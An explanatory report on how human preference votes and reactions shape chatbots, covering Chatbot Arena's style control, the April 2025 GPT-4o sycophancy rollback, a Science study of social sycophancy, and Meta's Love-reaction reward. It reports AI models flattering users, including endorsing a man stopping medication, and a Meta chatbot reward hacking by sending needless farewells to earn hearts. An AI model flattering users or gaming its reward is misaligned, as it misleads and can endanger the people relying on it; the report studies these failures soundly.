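Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the size of the answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are practically the same length, and z is about 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but one is twice as long as the other, and z is 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the four features so that their effects are comparable and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

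P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(s_A − s_B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄]))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and each g is the weight of one style feature. LMSYS jointly fits the strengths and weights to the recorded votes. Each model has its own strength, but all models share the same four weights, so the weight on length represents how much voters in general favour a longer answer. The site then ranks the models by their strengths alone.

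For example, suppose two invented models, Plain and Florid, meet in 1,000 battles. In 800 of them, Florid's answer is 600 tokens long and Plain's is 200, and Florid wins 60%. In the other 200, the answers are equally long, and Florid wins 45%. Florid wins 570 battles in all, so the ordinary formula puts it ahead by ln(570/430), or 0.28.

We can now add length to the formula, leaving out the rescaling for simplicity. When the answers are equally long, z is zero, so the difference in strength alone must account for Florid's 45%. That difference is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. When Florid's answer is three times as long, z is 0.5 and the whole bracket must equal ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. The length term must then contribute 0.61, so the weight on length is about 1.2. With the same votes, Florid's strength is now 0.20 below Plain's instead of 0.28 above it, because the formula attributes Florid's lead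 to the length of its answers.

In Chatbot Arena's real votes, length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its otherwise equal rival would have a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%, while one more unit of lists would add less than a percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists came from the greater length of the answers that contain them.

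Correcting for style changed some models' rankings substantially. LMSYS published the changes for all prompts and for a subset of hard prompts. Models whose scores are too close to distinguish share a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
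| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini's fall fits the explanation that its lists and line breaks had helped it. But ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in both rankings, so a model could evidently please voters in ways that these four counts don't measure.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Length and quality can have a common cause. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and more likely to be right. If Florid's extra 400 tokens contained such an explanation, the correction has penalised it for substance.

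Refusals could distort the result in the other direction. They are usually short, and they often lose because they leave the question unanswered. The regression would attribute part of those losses to shortness, so the adjusted ranking would remove part of the penalty for refusing.

### From formatting to sentiment

None of the four features measures tone in the ordinary sense. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tried to include it by adding an emoji count and a label for the tone of each model's replies, from "very negative" to "very positive". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels and was instructed to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style and emotional expression.

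Voters preferred cheerful replies. Positive replies beat neutral ones 59% of the time, and very positive replies beat them 64% of the time. These raw win rates don't account for the possibility that cheerful replies were also longer or came from better models. In the full regression, which controls for both, the positive and very positive labels still had positive weights (0.015 and 0.029) and neutral had a negative one (−0.026), but all three were much smaller than the weight for length (0.238). Emojis had almost no effect. With the new features included, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

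Against the trend, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants rudeness. Because of such requests, no single tone is right for every reply.

The site's sample replies suggest another explanation. Its example of a very negative reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge "for the second time". The model replies that this never happened, that moving a country is impossible and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and a reader who had been misled would need to hear it. The example of a negative reply answers a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The model first tells the user that they didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes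 that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A justified contradiction is therefore rated as more negative than a condescending mistake. A developer who trained a model to avoid all replies labelled negative would risk teaching it not to contradict users.

### How the site adjusts its rankings today

Style control is now a regular part of the site. A public dataset Arena released in April 2026 contains rankings with and without it for text, images, web search and documents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

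LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category. The changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry for it, and the 2026 dataset has no separate sentiment-adjusted rankings. The site publishes its ranking code, so an outside researcher with suitable data could add a tone feature.

In 2026 the site also began to collect votes from the middle of conversations. It turned 10% of users' chats with a single chosen model into battles between two randomly selected models, and from May it counted these votes in the rankings. Because voters see the earlier messages, their votes should better reflect how well a reply fits into a conversation. Voters also showed a new bias towards models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term to the regression to cancel it out.

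Arena doesn't explain the advantage. Perhaps models from one company share a manner, and people dislike an abrupt change of voice halfway through a chat. If so, the correction removes a quirk of the voting and also some evidence about flow, which is one of the things OpenAI said it was trying to improve. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, went further with such corrections. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that gathers comparisons inside people's own chats and adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

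Since 30 July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. These reward models could easily reproduce the voters' average taste for length and cheerfulness.

### Llama 4 and the criticism of the site

The experimental Llama 4 Maverick that dropped under sentiment control was already controversial. In April 2025 Meta had put that version on the site but released a different one to the public. Willison quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the rankings and promised to tighten its rules. Willison also quotes a later podcast interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the released version ranked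 lower because it had no such tuning.

The ranking was misleading because developers consulting it would have credited the public model with votes won by a different model. Tuning a model towards what people like isn't wrong in itself, and OpenAI described its March 2026 release in similar terms.

At the end of that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, made a broader case against the site. The researchers, from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, said that some companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also found that makers of proprietary models got much more of the site's data than makers of open ones, which let the proprietary developers fit their models to the site's voters. The site had also dropped many models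 from its battles without telling their developers, they found.

Private testing would inflate scores even if nobody tuned anything. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 8 points. The highest of the 27 scores will, on average, be about 16 points above the true level, so a company that publishes only that score will tend to rank higher than it should.

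Arena still allows private testing. It argues that companies test many versions internally anyway, and that testing on the site gives the public a say in which ones go forward. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let every company test several versions, as the site's capacity allows. If a company releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants to list a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

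Fresh votes deal well with luck, because the lucky version will lose its extra 16 points. But a version that won because its manner suits the site's visitors will keep winning. The rules also let the company choose a system prompt, and tone is one of the easiest things to change with one, so even an identical model may sound different on the site and in a product.

### Measuring tone directly

A short program can count the headings in a reply, but judging whether the reply is friendly or evasive requires reading it. Several research teams have used language models to read replies and find the traits that distinguish one from another, then checked which traits people vote for.

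*VibeCheck* (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) measures how assistants differ in style and how well those differences predict votes. One language model reads pairs of answers and proposes traits on which two assistants differ, and a panel of other models judges each pair on each trait. The system keeps a trait if the judges can apply it consistently and if it helps to tell the assistants apart or to predict votes. In conversations comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, the judges rated Llama as friendlier, funnier and somewhat more controversial. The traits identified which assistant had written an answer 80% of the time but predicted the human vote only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of the main traits concerned stated confidence.

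*Feedback Forensics* (2025), by Findeis and colleagues, is a toolkit for tracking what the researchers call AI personality. It uses language models to label which of two replies shows more of a given trait, then compares those labels with people's choices to show developers which traits a set of votes would reward. The researchers applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena and two other collections, and also compared the personalities of popular models. A developer could test confident wording the same way, but would learn only whether people preferred it.

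Both methods depend on a language model to propose or recognise the traits in words. Movva and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), instead began with the replies' numerical representations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks them into a limited number of recurring features, then had a language model describe each feature. Across seven human feedback datasets, a few of these features accounted for most of what a black-box model could learn about people's preferences.

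The style people preferred depended heavily on who was choosing. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators in two of the other collections disliked them. Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples and trained on the corrected data, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the labels changed the resulting model. A developer who trained on the raw votes to make an assistant less preachy would remove necessary refusals along with needless ones.

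### Checking whether the claims are true

On 14 July 2026 the site introduced a ranking that combines votes with a fact check. Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. A system of search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and the reply with the higher average wins the factual comparison. The combined ranking, which users have to switch on, weights the votes at 75% and the factual comparisons at 25%.

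By then Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims. In text conversations, 87% of claims were true, and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with popularity. As Arena gave accuracy more weight, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models stayed the same or rose, while those of Anthropic's and Google's stayed the same or fell. Arena presents the new ranking as an answer to the worry that a stylish reply can hide its errors. The factual check addresses that worry more directly than style control, which discounts style without checking for errors.

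In the factual comparison, an assistant that makes a true claim ties with one that makes no claim, and an assistant that makes a false claim loses to one that makes none. Answering "I don't know" is therefore not penalized in this comparison, though it will probably lose votes. Arena says it wants to capture the harm done by "confident misstatements", but its published method has no step that rates how confidently a reply words a claim. As described, it would give a false claim introduced by "possibly" the same low probability as one introduced by "definitely".

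LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible feature for style control, and a program could easily count hedges such as "probably" and "perhaps" too. But the resulting weight would be an average over all the hedges in all the votes, so it would not reflect whether an assistant hedges the answers it gets wrong. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 20 wrong and hedge 20 answers. The first hedges 15 of its wrong answers, while the second hedges at random and so hedges only about four of its wrong answers. A reader who double-checks every hedged answer will catch 15 of the first assistant's mistakes and about four of the second's, but style control would adjust their scores by about the same amount because they used the same number of hedges.

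Arena's factual data could help test whether an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because it already contains an estimate of whether each claim is true. Someone would still have to rate how firmly the assistant worded each claim, and then count how often the claims marked "probably" were right.

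## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, but those votes affect a model's behavior only if a developer trains on them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Within days users complained that ChatGPT praised whatever they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

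The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to the account OpenAI published a week later. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week.

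The old system prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison first blamed the old instruction but later added that OpenAI had ruled it out as the cause, which points to the training.

Some of the praise was merely absurd. In Willison's favourite example, ChatGPT calls a user's plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and says "You've clearly thought through every critical piece". Other replies were dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told a man who was giving up his medication that it was proud of him. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

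These replies also misstate confidence. The booster "clearly" signals certainty, but the model had little evidence that anyone had thought the business through. A sycophantic assistant's wording reflects what the user hopes to hear, so it is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI reviews an update in four main ways before release. It described what most of them had found in this case.

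| Stage | What OpenAI examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| "Vibe checks" | Expert staff's impressions from talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
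| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that decided the launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations mostly checked whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help. In the medication case, the user had no bad intentions and was himself the person at risk.

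The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though they didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and approval from real users, released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on the update, even though it is usually sensible to prefer data from many users to the impressions of a few colleagues. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up among its measures, so a good result showed that the training had worked but was poor evidence that the replies had become more useful. A larger trial would not have solved this, because adding users reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a liking for praise that most of them share.

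The public found the problem in a weekend, partly through screenshots. Someone reading a stranger's conversation can probably recognize ridiculous praise more easily than the person receiving it.

### How a new reward weakens an old one

The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. OpenAI's early explanation was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI published neither the scores nor the weights, so the numbers below are invented.

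Suppose a user shows the assistant a poor business plan. The main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs reward gives the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

frank = 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 1 − 0.6w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two replies score equally when 0.9w = 0.4, so the flattering reply wins once the thumbs reward has more than about 44% of the weight. The main reward still favours the frank reply by 0.4, but its share of the total is now too small to decide the outcome.

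Flattery can spread well before that point. If the two replies start out equally likely and β, the price of drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, the exp(score/β) rule gives these results:

| Weight of the thumbs reward | Frank reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 40% |
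| 60% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% |

At a weight of 40%, the frank reply still scores higher, but the assistant flatters the user 40% of the time. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would think that the main reward still determined how the assistant replied.

In the same example, two changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 42%, the frank reply scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.73. But if memory lets the assistant tailor its compliments to the user, and this raises the flattering reply's thumbs score from 0.9 to 1.0, its total rises to 0.77 and it beats the frank reply. With memory but no thumbs reward, the frank reply would have won easily. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

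### What a thumb records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether one person liked one reply, but not why. The same is true of a vote on Chatbot Arena. Presumably most replies get no rating, so the ratings come from people who felt strongly enough to click.

That selection can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank reply about their business plans, and 700 find it useful while 300 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied people and 5% of the annoyed ones click, the reply gets 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 32%. Another 1,000 people get a flattering reply, which delights 600 and leaves 400 unimpressed. If 5% of the delighted and 1% of the unimpressed click, it gets 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 88%. The frank reply satisfied more people and got a much lower rating. (These figures are invented too, but anyone who has read hotel reviews will recognise the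 pattern.)

People also rate a reply soon after reading it, when they know how it made them feel but not how its advice worked out. A user who is told that a plan is brilliant can rate the answer at once but may need a year to find out that it was wrong. OpenAI blamed this in its first statement, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-down also doesn't show why the user was unhappy. OpenAI says that it usually means something went wrong, which is why the signal is often useful. But a user may click it because the assistant got the tax deadline wrong, or because it correctly said that the deadline had passed. An honest "I'm not sure" might get the same response. A reward built from those clicks will penalise some correct answers that users didn't want to hear, along with some accurate hedges.

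Hired annotators have their own biases, but they usually judge replies to other people's questions, so they have less at stake than a user who hopes to hear that their own plan is brilliant. OpenAI did not disclose what its primary reward consisted of. If it relied heavily on judges with no personal interest in the conversation, that would help explain why it had restrained flattery and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward had not.

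### The study in *Science*

OpenAI's account shows that user feedback and flattery rose together in one update, which also contained other changes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the connection by experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They studied social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A reply can do this even when it contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", the answer both disagrees with the user and flatters them. A test that counts only agreement with false statements would miss this.

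The researchers first gave 11 models three kinds of prompt and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Mistral.

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was on average 48% higher than that of people, who endorsed the action 39% of the time.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
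- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47%.

The headline finding, which newspapers repeated, is that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. That figure may be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero by construction, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them, and 49 is also the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47.

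The 47% figure is also easy to misread, because it excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements produced a clear verdict. A typical model would therefore have explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements, which is still a lot. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are also old by now.

The three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, are more relevant to the use of feedback in training. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In one, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, they varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from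 their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat.

The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
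| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the endorsing replies more, and many described the model that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". They also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

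Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody compared flattering and frank replies side by side. The ratings are therefore a fairly good proxy for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which users also give to a single reply. The gain in rated quality is modest, about half a point in the live chat, but training can amplify it.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so some of the measured effect may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that participants often read them as approval. All participants were in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

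Cheng and colleagues found that whether a reply sounded friendly or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to fix sycophancy. An assistant with a neutral tone and no compliments can still tell users they were right to lie to their sister.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was only qualitative. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

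These changes do more to fix the review process than the reward. OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction, but in neither of its two accounts did it promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate click if people eventually resent bad advice. The *Science* study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since participants who got an endorsing reply were also more willing to come back. One conversation can't show how they would feel after a year, but a developer who measured satisfaction by how often people return might reward the same flattery.

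OpenAI now publishes some measurements of sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports the company's figures for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. In targeted tests, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The factual, health and content-rule scores in the 2026 system cards would not show whether an assistant praises a bad business plan.

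In October 2026 OpenAI gave a fuller account of its progress to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. It said it had consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new evaluation, which checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. The evaluation also covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships, where the harm from agreement is less obvious. OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4o, which the Journal linked to several suicides and other violent incidents after long conversations, though such links do not establish that the chatbot caused them.

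OpenAI also reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but a 1% failure rate per response would still give a 39% chance of at least one failure over 50 responses if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, in which case fewer conversations would contain a failure, but those that did would contain more of them.

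Some outside evidence supports this. The Journal cites researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Neither finding shows how often the models flatter people in ordinary conversation. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT again on 29 October to reduce flattering language, so the company evidently still saw room for improvement.

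### Why sycophancy is hard to measure

Even designing a fair test is difficult. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it answered "I agree with part of that". In a new chat, she said social media had made people lonelier, and it answered "Broadly, yes". She took this as a slight shift towards her stated opinion, but an assistant that consistently believed social media had done more harm than good would give the same two answers. A cleaner test would present the same claim once as the user's opinion and once as a stranger's. If the assistant agrees only in part with the stranger but broadly with the user, its stated confidence depends on whose opinion the claim is said to be.

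In another test that came closer to this, she said that AI-generated writing was usually easy to identify, first as someone who knew little about AI and then as a technology journalist with 15 years' experience. The second time, ChatGPT said her experience "probably" gave her a better eye than most, but it still disputed the claim. A little deference is reasonable because expertise is evidence, so a test that counted all deference as sycophancy would be wrong.

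Anthropic uses an automatic classifier on real conversations, rather than invented prompts, to check whether its model Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged and gives praise in proportion to merit. In figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Questions on these two subjects often have no agreed right answer, so the classifier has to estimate how much praise an idea deserved, and its makers could be wrong about that too.

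### The Arizona lawsuit

On 14 October 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. In the complaint, she accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. She also claims that the design draws in users, including minors, to maximise the time they spend with the chatbot. Seven other states filed their own suits the same day. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims.

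These are allegations, and the evidence above counts against two of them. If "uniquely" means that rival chatbots lack the fault, Cheng and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since they show high rates of endorsement across models from seven developers. The two detailed accounts of sycophancy that OpenAI published in 2025 are some evidence against the charge of concealment, but they could also help the state because they show that the company knew user feedback could favour agreeable replies. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that all the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

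OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry", according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to its safeguards for teenagers and its reminders to take a break, and said teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is relevant to the claim about compulsive use, but a small number of teenagers could still be spending hours there. In its reported response, OpenAI does not address the allegation that ChatGPT is sycophantic by design.

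## Meta's Love reactions: a reward model built from user behaviour

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight the thumbs reward had in its GPT-4o update, or what effect that reward had on its own. Meta has published both for a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of Meta AI, its general chatbot, to earn more Love reactions, which are heart emojis that users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it.

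### Choosing and predicting the heart

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and connected with long-term satisfaction. To check the connection, they compared people's ratings on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they had used the chatbot. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For someone with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%.

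This is only a correlation. People who already enjoy chatbots probably leave more hearts and come back more often, so the figures don't show that a model that earned more hearts would keep more users.

To predict hearts, the team collected a million replies from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody ever leaves one. The team therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. They then gave a small Llama 3 model an output layer that produces a probability, which they call P[Love]. For a predicted probability p, the loss is

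−ln(p) if the reply got a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

A prediction of 0.1 therefore gives a loss of 2.30 when the user leaves a heart and 0.11 when they don't. Unlike the Bradley–Terry method, this method doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt, which are rare in ordinary use. In a side experiment on public data, breaking up the pairs reduced accuracy at predicting preferences by only about 3%.

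The label 0 covers both people who disliked a reply and people who liked it but didn't react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models what the user prefers separately from whether the user acts. As with thumbs, differences in how often people react can distort the totals. If satisfied readers react ten times as often to a farewell as to an answer about tax, the farewell gets ten times as many hearts even when people like the two equally.

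P[Love] ranked a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time, and its scores depended little on length. But Han and colleagues found it "poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses" and expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to address that problem.

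They also checked whether the scores predicted live user behaviour. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they averaged P[Love] over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in hearts during each version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, which is impressive, but none of the ten models had been trained to raise the score. A model trained to raise it can find ways to do so that users don't care for.

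### The live trial

Meta trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight of P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a prompt in the Love set could score highest without being checked for helpfulness.

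| Result | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions, live A/B test | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

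Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The 9.7% gain has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Meta assigned users to versions but calculated it as if every prompt came from a different person. The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

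If the share of hearts in the retention analysis means hearts per reply, those 28 extra hearts, a gain of 0.028 percentage points, would also be associated with only about 0.02% higher odds of a user staying.

Meta puts the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as the training method suggests, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% of the time for the moderate version. Meta's summary generously says the training behind the 28% gain maintained helpfulness and safety. The published results include no test of factual accuracy or stated confidence, even though the team knew that P[Love] was weak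 on facts.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Usually the user has already decided to leave before the chatbot says goodbye. P[Love] learned the association between goodbyes and hearts, and training then made the chatbot overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", even with users who weren't leaving. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a new farewell each time.

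Han and colleagues call this reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) and report it only for the aggressive version. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" also nearly tripled, and the number of questions at the end of replies fell by about half in both versions. Some of those questions were padding, such as "How can I help you further?", but a question can also be the honest response when the assistant lacks the information to answer.

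Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The team suggests that future work count P[Love] only for replies that also score well on helpfulness. This would still allow a farewell where the user expects one.

### What Meta did next

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for company and entertainment on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict whether users would leave hearts, thumbs or written comments, and whether they would continue chatting within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continuing, and used them to help select replies for fine-tuning. They judged such predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in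 reinforcement learning.

One reason is that users tend not to rate a clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer that follows it, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores a wordy answer higher than a clarifying question. Users also give thumbs-up at the end of chats, where pleasantries are common. The predictions also depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

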